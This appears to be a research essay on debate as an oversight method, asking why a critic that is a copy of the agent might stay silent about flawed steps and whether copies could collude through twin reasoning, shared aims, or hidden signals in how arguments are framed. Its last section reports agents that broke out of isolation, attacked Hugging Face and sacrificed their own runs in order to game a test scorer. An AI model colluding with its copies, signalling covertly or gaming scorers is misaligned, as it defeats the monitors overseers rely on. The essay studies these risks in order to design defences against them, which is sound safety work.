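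Making the judge much weaker is a poor way to create a gap between judge and debaters. In tests by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of one judge, the small open model Gemma-3-4B-IT, fell from 72.3% before the debates to 47.5% after them. It had more to learn from the debaters than a stronger judge would, but it was also easier to mislead.

Replacing one copy with a jury of copies doesn't solve the problem either. Carro and colleagues gave panels of seven language models different beliefs about a topic, let them read a debate, and then had them discuss it. On panels made up of different models, the discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven judges were instances of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop could be due to chance. On these panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

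### A copy with more time to think

Kokotajlo suggested instead using copies of the agent as judges and giving them more time to think. For example, a copy could spend 10,000 tokens examining a step that the agent wrote in 1,000, so any trick in the step would have to get past a model that has the same knowledge as the agent and has thought for much longer. The judge would also improve whenever the agent did.

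Some evidence supports giving the judge more time to reason. Kenton and colleagues' judge became much less reliable when it could not reason before its verdict. Even with a rebuttal, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary judge was with a single critique.

But a longer allowance doesn't ensure that the judge will use it. The judge that cut its responses from 3,000 words to 500 had not been retrained and could have kept checking thoroughly, but Alice's solutions had changed in ways that made it check less. A developer could require the judge to work through the step itself before reading the debate, and then to test each of the critic's claims separately. Elasky and colleagues also told their judges to verify the solution for themselves, but the weaker ones still merely summarised the arguments.

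Giving the judge more thinking time also weakens the case for a debate. If the judge thinks for longer than the critic, it may already have found any flaw the critic can name. The critic would still help when the judge accepts a wrong step too quickly, but the developer might get the same benefit by using the debate's tokens to let the judge inspect the step for longer. With less thinking time, the judge would need the critic more but would also be easier to fool.

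The developer must also decide whether the judge's weights change during training. Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit the source's flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something is added to prevent this. They regard debate as that addition. A judge that always uses the agent's current weights isn't fixed, so an old trick might stop working. However, the debaters' rewards train the model to persuade, not to judge correctly. A model that has learned a trick might recognise it more easily when judging, or find it more convincing, and no experiment has measured which happens.

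In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a learning problem and prove that a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns. They also show that an adversarial debate isn't always the best way to learn from a judge. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with good average accuracy is good enough, or that a debate is the best way to use one.

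A more cautious design would freeze a copy of the agent as the judge and replace it with a newer copy only if the new one agrees with people at least as often on test debates. The frozen copy would gradually fall behind the agent, so the critic would become more useful to the judge. The judge could also train on problems with known answers. Bob's success at classifying solutions suggests that a debating model can learn this task.

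Before running debates, a developer can estimate how much they would help a copy of the agent acting as judge. The same model can classify a sample of steps with known labels twice, first with the tokens and information the judge would have, then with those the critic would have. If the second score is no higher, the critic probably has little to add.

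## Failures of copies that are not collusion

When a bad step gets a high score and the critic raised no useful objection, the two debaters may have colluded, but there are also more ordinary explanations. The critic may have the same misconception as the agent, or it may have learned that the judge ignores such objections. It may tend to agree with whatever it reads, or the flaw may be too hard for either debater to find. None of these explanations requires the debaters to share an aim, and each problem needs a different remedy.

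### Copies that miss the same flaw

A shared error is a mistake that all copies make because they are the same model. Even different models share some errors. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered 198 graduate-level science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. On one question they calculated an energy of 1900 kJ per mole, but the answer key gave 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. All four followed the convention of reporting energy per mole. A critic that followed the same convention would not object to that step.

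Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how common such agreement is, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

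Comparing accurate models is tricky because two models that are usually right will agree often by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two such models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of answers. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version also accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the problem may grow as models improve.

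Copies of one model share many more errors than different models do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of separate runs of the same model, where 0 means that the runs err independently. At that correlation, if a model is wrong on 30% of questions, a second copy is wrong about 78% of the time when the first is. N copies are then worth roughly N / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.679) independent forecasters, or 1.4 for ten copies. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

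Copies can make correlated errors without coordinating. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two runs of the same model and 0.591 for runs of different models. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, almost no correlation remained between runs of the same model. On each question, the runs had independently erred in the same direction.

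These figures are for answering questions, while a critic has to check a step, which is often easier. The best direct evidence on checking comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the others' wrong answers, without being told who wrote them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a model that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of comparable errors of its own.

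Having the model solve the problem again without seeing its wrong answer didn't help much, because it reached the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. A narrower check worked better. The model first worked out which detail in the image would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, and a fresh copy then looked only for that detail. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. A critic in a step-level debate could ask the judge a similarly narrow question, but it would first have to think of an alternative to the step. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to text, and these models had no opponent and no reward for finding errors.

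Using a different model as the critic would catch some shared errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 responses. Larger models made about as many of these repeated errors as smaller ones, though they made fewer other errors. But the repeated errors were often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors.

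Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a model. A review by a fresh copy of that model and a review by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by copies found 42.7%. This is weak evidence, because Song could not verify the records of the copies' reviews, and the different model may have been a better reviewer.

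Some errors would get past any critic now available. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, though faulty answer keys may explain a few of these failures. Choosing a different model as the critic can also involve a trade-off between independence and accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used models as judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a leading model and an open-weight one. The open-weight judges were more independent but less accurate, and an independent critic is of little use if it doesn't understand the step.

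### A judge that prefers text like its own

A judge that is a copy of the agent may approve a step because it reads like what the judge would have written. The critic then gains nothing from a valid objection, and training may gradually teach it to stop raising such objections. An observer would then see only that the critic is silent, not that the judge's preference caused the silence. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and researchers have not observed it in a step-level debate.

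*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own texts above others' texts when people consider the two equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. But a model's high rating of its own text can be correct, so later work has tried to separate bias from real quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested self-preference on tasks with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on problems that the judge solved badly. It decreased when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

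Another approach is to compare how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time, the cause may be the difficulty of the problem rather than bias, and the judge might be equally likely to vote for the other model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

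Apparent self-preference can disappear after controlling for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten judges seemed to show self-preference. Two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad accounted for part of this, and differences in quality explained the rest. With all ten judges in the analysis, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any dimension, though the judges varied a lot.

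This seems to conflict with the medical-image result, where every model favoured its own errors, but a model can accept its own error because it holds the same misconception, without preferring its own style. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that nine judges marking other models' answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's to be right, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

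When the judge is a copy of the agent, gaps in knowledge that it shares with the agent are probably a bigger problem than a preference for its own style. That preference should largely cancel out when the judge compares two candidate steps, because the same agent wrote both, but nothing offsets it when the judge approves or rejects a single step.

### Debaters that drift into agreement

Much of the research on "multi-agent debate" studies something closer to a group discussion than to a debate before a judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer becomes the group's answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested such discussions in groups of three, including groups of three copies of the same model. On a broad test of knowledge, the accuracy of three copies of the weak model Mistral-7B fell from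 33.6% to 24.4% after two rounds of discussion. The accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a percentage point on each of the paper's three tests. Across the groups, models often abandoned correct answers after reading incorrect reasoning.

The prompt told the models to use the other answers "as additional advice", so agreeing was a reasonable way to follow the instructions, though it could look like debaters holding back criticism of each other. Nobody rewarded the models for winning, either. The experiment shows that models can be too ready to agree, but it doesn't show that debaters would remain so if they earned reward by disagreeing.

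In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared cooperative and competitive instructions. Pairs of different models had to decide whether another model's response contained an error. When instructed to reach a consensus, they often repeated each other's arguments almost word for word. A stronger model would give up its correct judgement to agree with a weaker one, so the pair performed near the average of the two instead of better than both.

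When each debater was instructed to win, invented evidence and overconfident claims largely replaced the repetition and misled the judge. These goals came from the prompts, and no debater was trained on the verdicts. A critic in a step-level debate starts out as an ordinary model with similar habits, so it may well agree too readily at first. Constant-sum rewards should train this out, provided that the critic sometimes objects and the judge sometimes accepts the objection, because training can only reinforce objections that succeed.

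Chen, Niu and colleagues also prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee informative arguments. If the judge ignores the critic, the critic earns the same reward for a precise objection as for an empty one. If the critic then writes only empty objections, the judge is right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so the situation can persist. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

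This matters for diagnosing collusion because every player in it pursues only its own reward. The proof describes the worst case, and the researchers note that competitive debate was informative in other experiments. A developer can make this outcome less likely by training the judge to act on objections that turn out to be right.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An argument is obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither side can locate, even if the critic knows the conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments with human debaters.

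For example, suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The proposer divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no divisor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so at least one claim is false, though the proposer doesn't need to know which. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its divisors, so the critic can know that the argument fails. But it can't tell the judge which claim is false, because finding a divisor of such a number may take more computation than anyone has.

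In this example, the critic could win by showing the judge the result of the quick test. In many other cases, it would have only a general sense that the conclusion is implausible. The rules can't let the critic win by insisting that there is an error somewhere, since it could say the same about a valid argument. An honest critic may then have nothing specific to say, and its silence would look like collusion.

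Short steps help if the flaw lies within one of them, but even a short step can be hard to check. The one-line claim "No number in the 417th range divides N" may be impossible to verify. A claim that an approach looks promising can be just as hard to check, because it may depend on many small considerations.

Scoring steps separately can also hide small doubts that add up. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge could reasonably approve every step even though the chain as a whole is probably wrong.

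Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The debate has these stages:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues about that claim in the same way, until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge.

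The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it believes one of 100 claims is false but doesn't know which, it can give each a 99% probability of being true. To gain an advantage, the prover has to pick a claim whose estimate is wrong in a direction it can predict, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is.

In earlier versions of this kind of debate, a dishonest debater could force an honest one to solve a problem that needed far more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in their version, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. This suits debates between copies, because copies have equal ability. But the proof assumes stability, which roughly means that tiny changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the conclusion.

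The 100-step chain shows why this assumption matters. Raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole chain is right from 37% to 90%. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so the argument isn't stable. An honest prover would need an argument that tolerates small errors, such as one that reaches the conclusion in several independent ways. It is an open question how much ordinary reasoning has this property, but a long derivation in which every line depends on the one before seems unlikely to have it.

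### Asking the critic alone

A developer can rule out some of these explanations by testing the critic outside the debate on steps with known flaws, such as ones the developer planted. If the critic left a flawed step unchallenged in the debate, the developer gives the same model that step again, with the same context and the same number of tokens, but without an opponent or a judge. The developer rewards the model for saying correctly whether the step is flawed and where. The test should also include sound steps, so that the model can't maximize its reward by objecting to everything.

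If the critic finds the flaw alone but stays silent in the debate, neither a shared error nor an obfuscated argument can explain the silence. The developer should repeat both the solo test and the debate to rule out chance, since a critic that finds the flaw in half of its attempts will often miss it in a single debate. If it finds the flaw in seven of eight attempts alone and in none of eight debates, chance is an unlikely explanation. Rewarding the critic through further training can complicate the test, because the critic might learn to find flaws that it couldn't see before. Comparing its first attempts with its later ones would help to reveal this.

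The closest existing experiment is by Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't. Tsui inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished response. The blind spot is the share of corrections lost when the error appears as the model's own:

1 − (success rate with the error as the model's own) / (success rate with the error as the user's).

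If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 20% of errors in its own response, its blind spot is the relative drop, 75%. The average over 14 open models that don't reason at length was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models had the knowledge but weren't using it. However, when Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. For the errors they missed, the experiment can't distinguish between a lack of knowledge and a failure to use it.

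Tsui's models had no opponent to protect, yet they passed over errors they could correct. Passing the ask-alone test therefore doesn't prove that a critic colluded. The developer can check the remaining explanations by changing one feature of the debate at a time.

| Possible cause of the silence | Change to the debate |
|---|---|
| The critic treats the step as its own text | Present the step as another author's |
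| The critic gives in to the proposer's confidence | Have the critic write before it reads the defence |
| The objection doesn't fit the word limit | Allow a longer critique |
| The judge ignores valid objections | Use a judge that checks objections against the known flaw |

If the critic objects after one of the first three changes, the feature that was changed probably caused its silence. An objection after the fourth change, a new judge, is harder to interpret. The new judge also changes how much a critic loses by staying silent, so a colluding critic might start to object too.

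A failure in the ask-alone test is ambiguous too. The critic may be unable to see the flaw, or it may be withholding the flaw both in the debate and when asked alone.

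## The conditions under which copies would collude

A critic that leaves out an objection has colluded only if raising it would have improved the critic's score and the critic withheld it to serve an aim it shares with the proposer. A critic that expects the judge to ignore the objection doesn't expect to lose any score by leaving it out, and a critic that agrees with whatever it reads isn't pursuing an aim. A critic can also collude without staying completely silent, for example by raising a trivial flaw and leaving out a serious one.

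In the clearest case of collusion over a flawed step, five conditions hold:

1. The copies share an aim beyond the debate score, and approval of the step serves it.
2. Each copy expects the others to act as it does.
3. The copies can settle what to leave unsaid without openly agreeing on it.
4. The aim is worth more to the critic than the score it gives up.
5. The judge can't find the flaw alone.

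A critic with a strong enough aim would stay silent regardless of what it expected other copies to do, so its expectations about them matter most when its aim is weak.

### A constant-sum score contains no motive

The proposer's score is r, the share of approving votes, and the critic's score is 1 − r. A critic can give part of its score to the proposer by staying silent, but their combined score stays the same.

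*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a two-player zero-sum game and uses the standard result that every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same expected payoff. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Two debaters who care only about their scores therefore have nothing to negotiate over.

Repetition doesn't help the copies collude here, though it makes cooperation possible in many other games, where a player can accept a loss today in return for a favour tomorrow. Suppose two copies each propose one flawed step and criticise the other's. An objection leaves a step with r = 0.25, and silence leaves it with r = 0.75. If both critics object, each copy earns 0.75 as critic and 0.25 as proposer, for a total of 1. If both stay silent, each earns 0.25 as critic and 0.75 as proposer, again for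 a total of 1. A pact of silence therefore gains them nothing, and either copy could earn 1.5 by objecting while the other stays silent.

Repeating the debate, even a thousand times, gives the copies no reason to collude if their total reward is fixed. Each copy can secure its equilibrium payoff in every debate by playing as well as it can, so it has no reason to accept less. Because the total is fixed, neither copy can gain unless the other accepts less. This argument assumes that both copies value early and late rewards alike. An impatient debater could give a patient one later wins in exchange for earlier ones, and both would prefer the trade, but copies with the same weights have little reason to differ in patience.

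If copies collude under a constant-sum score, then, something other than the debaters' own scores must be moving them.

### Scoring rules that leave something to share

A developer can create a joint gain by accident. Kovařík and Carey give the examples of a rule that rewards both debaters when both answers seem good and a rule that penalises both when the debate is inconclusive. They describe the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

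Whether draws are safe depends on how they are scored. A draw that gives each debater 0.5 keeps the total at 1. A draw that gives each 0.6 raises it to 1.2, and two copies could then gain by leaving every debate undecided. Elasky and colleagues' looser rules allow both debaters to win, so training under them would reward two copies for agreeing whenever the judge couldn't tell that both were wrong. Agreement alone doesn't create this incentive in the 2018 game, where both debaters may give the same answer but the judge still has to pick a winner.

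Length penalties are a milder case. Kenton and colleagues deducted reward for words beyond the limit. If neither debater receives the deducted amount, the total falls below 1 whenever someone writes too much. For example, if a long critique and a long rebuttal are each penalized 0.1, the pair receives 0.8 instead of 1. Both debaters then gain from keeping the exchange short, which could mean leaving out a flaw that takes many words to explain. The developer can keep the total constant by adding each deduction to the opponent's reward, or by having software cut the text off at the limit.

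Step-level debate has a less obvious surplus, because the agent also earns r for having written the step. The agent, proposer and critic together earn 1 + r, which is 1.25 when r = 0.25 and 1.75 when r = 0.75. A critic that cares only about its own score has no reason to want the extra 0.5. A copy that cares about the reward of every copy, whatever its role, has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in the step, even if it has no aim beyond reward. No reward rule can hold both the debaters' total and the three-role total constant, because they differ by the agent's reward, which has to depend on the verdict. The developer can remove the surplus by letting the agent defend its own step and rewarding it only once, as Kenton and colleagues did with Alice.

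Some researchers want debaters to cooperate. Chen and colleagues propose a debate in which each side fills in points the other has missed, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and states how confident it is, while software checks that quotations match the source exactly. Lechner and colleagues, whose proofs also count against always making debaters opponents, call training with cooperating agents promising and underexplored. Cooperation suits debaters that aim for a correct judgment. If the copies have some other aim, cooperation removes the reward for exposing each other, and the quotation-checking software can't detect omissions.

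### Where a shared aim could come from

Identical weights give copies a common aim only if the aim is about how the world turns out and not about which copy succeeds. Two copies of a chess program playing each other both aim to win, and they can't both do so. Two copies in a debate could work together if both aimed to get a reasoning step approved, but a critic's prompt and reward encourage it to aim at winning the debate, which sets it against the other copy.

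A common aim could still arise in several ways. A model might have learned to value reward no matter who receives it, in which case the three-role surplus would give the copies a motive to collude. It might have learned to help other agents finish their tasks. It might aim to preserve a trait that training would otherwise remove, and so favor approval of steps that express it. These are conjectures about models in general, and no experiment has found such an aim in a step-level debater.

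Even if a copy has such an aim, most reasoning steps have nothing to do with it. An algebra mistake in a homework problem doesn't further the aim, so a colluding critic would point it out and earn the score. It would stay silent only on the few steps that matter to the aim, and could otherwise look like an excellent critic.

Debaters can also endanger the judge without sharing an aim. The forum post *The "AI Debate" Debate* considers debaters that each want to control how the debate is settled. An adversary makes it harder for either one to mislead the human operator, but the post's author isn't much reassured by this if both push the operator in dangerous directions. The author compares them to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots sometimes collide, but someone will probably score. A commenter replied that debate is meant to work because an honest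 debater can match a malicious one, and that it fails without such a match. If both copies wanted control, there would be no honest debater. This wouldn't be collusion, since each copy would want control for itself, and a constant-sum score wouldn't prevent it.

### What silence costs the critic

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write the objective of a debater with a hidden aim as

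U = Φ + λΨ.

Φ is success at the official task, such as winning the debate. Ψ measures how well the debate serves the other aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim.

The same form gives the value of the critic's silence to each copy. In an invented example, a flawed step gets a share r = 0.75 of the votes if the critic says nothing and r = 0.25 if it speaks. Full approval of the step is worth λ to each copy, so a share r is worth λr. If λ is 1, a copy cares as much about having the step fully approved as about winning every vote in a debate.

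A critic that reasons for its role alone compares these two values:

- Silence: 0.25 + 0.75λ
- Speaking: 0.75 + 0.25λ

Silence is better for the critic only if λ exceeds 1, because the critic's total, 1 − r + λr, equals 1 + (λ − 1)r, which otherwise doesn't rise with r. This threshold doesn't depend on the invented vote shares, so a weak aim can't make such a critic collude, however many votes its silence would win for the step.

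The result changes for a copy that treats its choice as determining what all copies do. Suppose it plays proposer and critic equally often. Its debate score averages 0.5 if all critics stay silent, because it gains as proposer what it loses as critic, and also averages 0.5 if all critics speak. Only the aim then makes a difference, bringing the copy's average to 0.5 + 0.75λ for silence and 0.5 + 0.25λ for speaking, so silence is better for any positive λ. With λ = 0.01, the copy would average 0.5075 by staying silent and 0.5025 by speaking.

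Sometimes the critic can pursue a hidden aim without losing any score. Holland and colleagues study a debater that considers only arguments that win often enough, then picks those that best serve its hidden aim. In their mathematical model, small biases in a debater's claims don't change the outcome of the debate. A critic facing a step with two flaws could similarly win by naming the one whose repair doesn't hurt its aim. The step would still get a low score, but the agent would learn to avoid only the flaw the critic named. The model shows that a debater can be honest and win while still having room to pursue something else. It includes only one debater with a hidden aim, so it doesn't show that copies with a common aim would cooperate to do so.

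### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

The two ways of reasoning about λ match the two sides of an old dispute in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In the twin version, the players are exact copies and can expect to make the same choice, so some philosophers hold that each should cooperate.

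A small shared aim turns a debate between copies into a prisoner's dilemma. A debate for score alone isn't one, because the pair has nothing to gain from colluding. The next table uses copies A and B again, with λ set at 0.2. Each copy criticises one flawed step and defends the other. Each cell gives A's total for both debates, including the value of the approvals.

| | B stays silent | B speaks |
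|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| A speaks | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A earns 0.4 more by speaking, whatever B does. But each earns 1.1 if both speak and 1.3 if both stay silent. This dilemma holds for every λ between 0 and 1. When λ is above 1, A does better by staying silent whatever B does, so the dilemma disappears.

Under causal decision theory, A should choose by the effects of its choice. A's choice can't affect B, which runs separately, so A should speak. Under evidential decision theory, A should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If A stays silent, B has probably done so too, so A should stay silent. Critics of the evidential view object that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. If a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung disease, giving up cigarettes would be a sign of good health but wouldn't protect anyone.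 Defenders can answer that copies are different, because the same reasoning produces both choices. Functional decision theory builds on this answer. Under it, A should choose as if setting the output of the procedure that both copies run, which for exact copies also means staying silent.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and a language model need not follow any of these theories consistently. A critic's twin is the critic in another debate. It is easy to mistake the proposer it faces for the twin, but the proposer loses nothing when the critic stays silent. The two critics read different steps, have different contexts and sample their words at random, so one might speak when the other doesn't.

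Imperfect twins need a stronger aim. Let p be the amount by which A's silence raises the probability, in A's view, that B stays silent too. Silence then pays if

λ > (1 − p) / (1 + p).

With p = 0 the threshold is 1, the same as for the critic that reasons only for its own role. With p = 0.5 it is about 0.33, and with p = 0.9 about 0.05. No one has measured p for critics in a debate. The errors of separate runs are strongly correlated, which suggests that copies often err together. But those are errors about facts, and it is unclear how well they predict strategic choices.

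Similarity alone favours neither speaking nor silence. Copies that think alike could all speak, and when λ = 0, twin reasoning gives them no reason to prefer silence. Twin reasoning only means that a weak aim is enough for collusion where a strong one would otherwise be needed.

### Settling on silence without a message

Copies might be able to collude without communicating, whereas people who want to fix prices or rig an auction usually have to talk to each other first. Staying silent about a step is an obvious way to collude, and a model can predict what another run of itself would find obvious. If a copy understands that a step serves their common aim, it can assume that other copies would understand this too.

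To collude without a message, the critic has to recognise that a step serves an aim the copies share. This is difficult because the reason it serves that aim may lie in the agent's private reasoning, which the critic doesn't see, or in later steps, which don't exist yet. A critic that reads only an odd line of code can't know whether it is a blunder or part of something the copies want, so by default it would object and take the score. Collusion of this kind is therefore easiest when the purpose is clear from the step itself, but then a person is also more likely to recognise it.

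Copies could close this gap if one of them signalled to the other. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater usually has several true things it could say, and that how it selects, frames and orders them can carry information beyond their content. In their model, each round may reveal only a little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They add a check for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits such signalling but does not eliminate it. Their analysis concerns what a debate's record reveals to the verifier, so applying it to copies that read each other's arguments is an extrapolation. Step-level debates of one or two short turns would leave little room for such signals, although the agent's own steps form a much longer text.

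Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would be a strong defence against lies if the debaters are trying to win. If the copies share an aim, however, it might help them collude by revealing the aim of the agent's defender to the critic, information the critic would otherwise lack. Whether sharing activations helps or hurts would therefore depend on the copies' aims, which the developer is still trying to find out.

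### Flaws the judge would miss

If the judge would find a flaw without help, the critic's silence has no effect. In the invented example, r would be 0.25 whether or not the critic pointed out the flaw. Collusion matters only for steps whose flaws the judge would miss alone, which are the steps a developer uses debate to check.

A weak judge misses more flaws on its own, so a critic that stays silent is more likely to get a flawed step approved. A judge that is a copy of the agent would miss fewer flaws, but it might also share the critic's aim. The critic would then not need to hide the flaw, because the judge could recognise it and still approve the step. In the commenter's scheme, the judge model learns from a person's choices, which encourages it to reject such a step, but only if the person can also recognise the flaw.

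A judge could also discourage the critic from staying silent by telling it that the judge suspects an unreported flaw. If the critic thinks its objection will come out anyway, keeping quiet would lose it the score without serving any aim. Kovařík and Carey mention a more formal version, a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. If copies of the same model conducted the second debate, they could withhold criticism of each other there too.

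### What changes when every step has its own debate

Scoring each step replaces one debate about a whole solution with hundreds or thousands of small ones. Under myopic training, no reward flows between them, so a copy that does its opponent a favour can't benefit from it later. This rules out schemes of mutual favours, even under scoring rules that leave a joint gain across debates. It doesn't rule out a joint gain within a single debate, such as when a draw is rewarded too highly, and it doesn't directly prevent collusion towards an aim outside the reward. Copies that use twin reasoning don't need favours returned, because each already expects the others to be silent.

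Small debates can also make each silence less valuable. Suppose a flawed plan is worth 20 to each copy, where winning every vote in a debate is worth 1. In a single debate about the whole plan, λ would be 20, and even a critic that reasons only for its own role would stay silent. If the plan's value is divided equally over 100 steps, each debated separately, λ is 0.2 per step. That critic would then object at every step, but a perfect twin would still stay silent.

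This dilution disappears if the whole plan fails when the judge rejects any one step. A critic that expects all the other steps to pass then has the entire 20 at stake in its own debate. But the plan now depends on all 100 critics staying silent. If each had an independent 3% chance of speaking up, only about 5% of such plans would get through without a critic objecting. The true share would be higher because the copies' choices would not be independent, though a judge that sometimes rejected steps without a critic's help would lower it.

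Another advantage of using new debaters for every step is that they have no stake in defending a lie told earlier. Irving and colleagues described a variant of debate with this advantage, in which a new pair of debaters makes each pair of statements. They also noted a drawback. The judge must decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate is good, which can be harder than deciding who won, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. Step-level debate has the same drawback. And if an aim that leads copies to collude is in the weights, every new copy will have it too.

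Short debates may also limit how far ahead the debaters look. *The “AI Debate” Debate* asks how farsighted a system that only writes text must be before it becomes dangerous. The author is fairly confident that a system that cares only about the operator's very next response would never construct a catastrophic argument, and suggests starting with short horizons and lengthening them only until the system becomes useful. A commenter objected that a long message could do harm even if its writer only wanted to influence the next response, and thought that a system limited to one word per message would probably be safe but useless. A 100-word critique of one step is near the cautious end of this range. Both were discussing what a system optimises, but training with a short horizon doesn't guarantee that the model will care only about the short term.

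### What instances of a model have done together

Researchers have not caught two trained debaters colluding over a step. The most extensive evidence that instances of a model coordinate comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure and sent over 70,000 messages and files within days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

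About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were instances of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cooperation extended beyond exact copies. None of them were debating each other. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved in the permitted way, so they had a common interest in tricking the scorer, and none gained when another failed. The incident therefore can't show that copies would hold back against each other if it meant losing a contest.

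It does bear on some of the conditions for collusion. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes how agents recruited "sacrificial" members of the group to end their runs and submit, at the risk of failing their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. This is the closest observed parallel to a critic giving up its score for a common aim. But recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, and some volunteers already believed that the scorer would disqualify them. These agents expected to lose their score anyway, unlike a critic that stays silent when it could have earned one.

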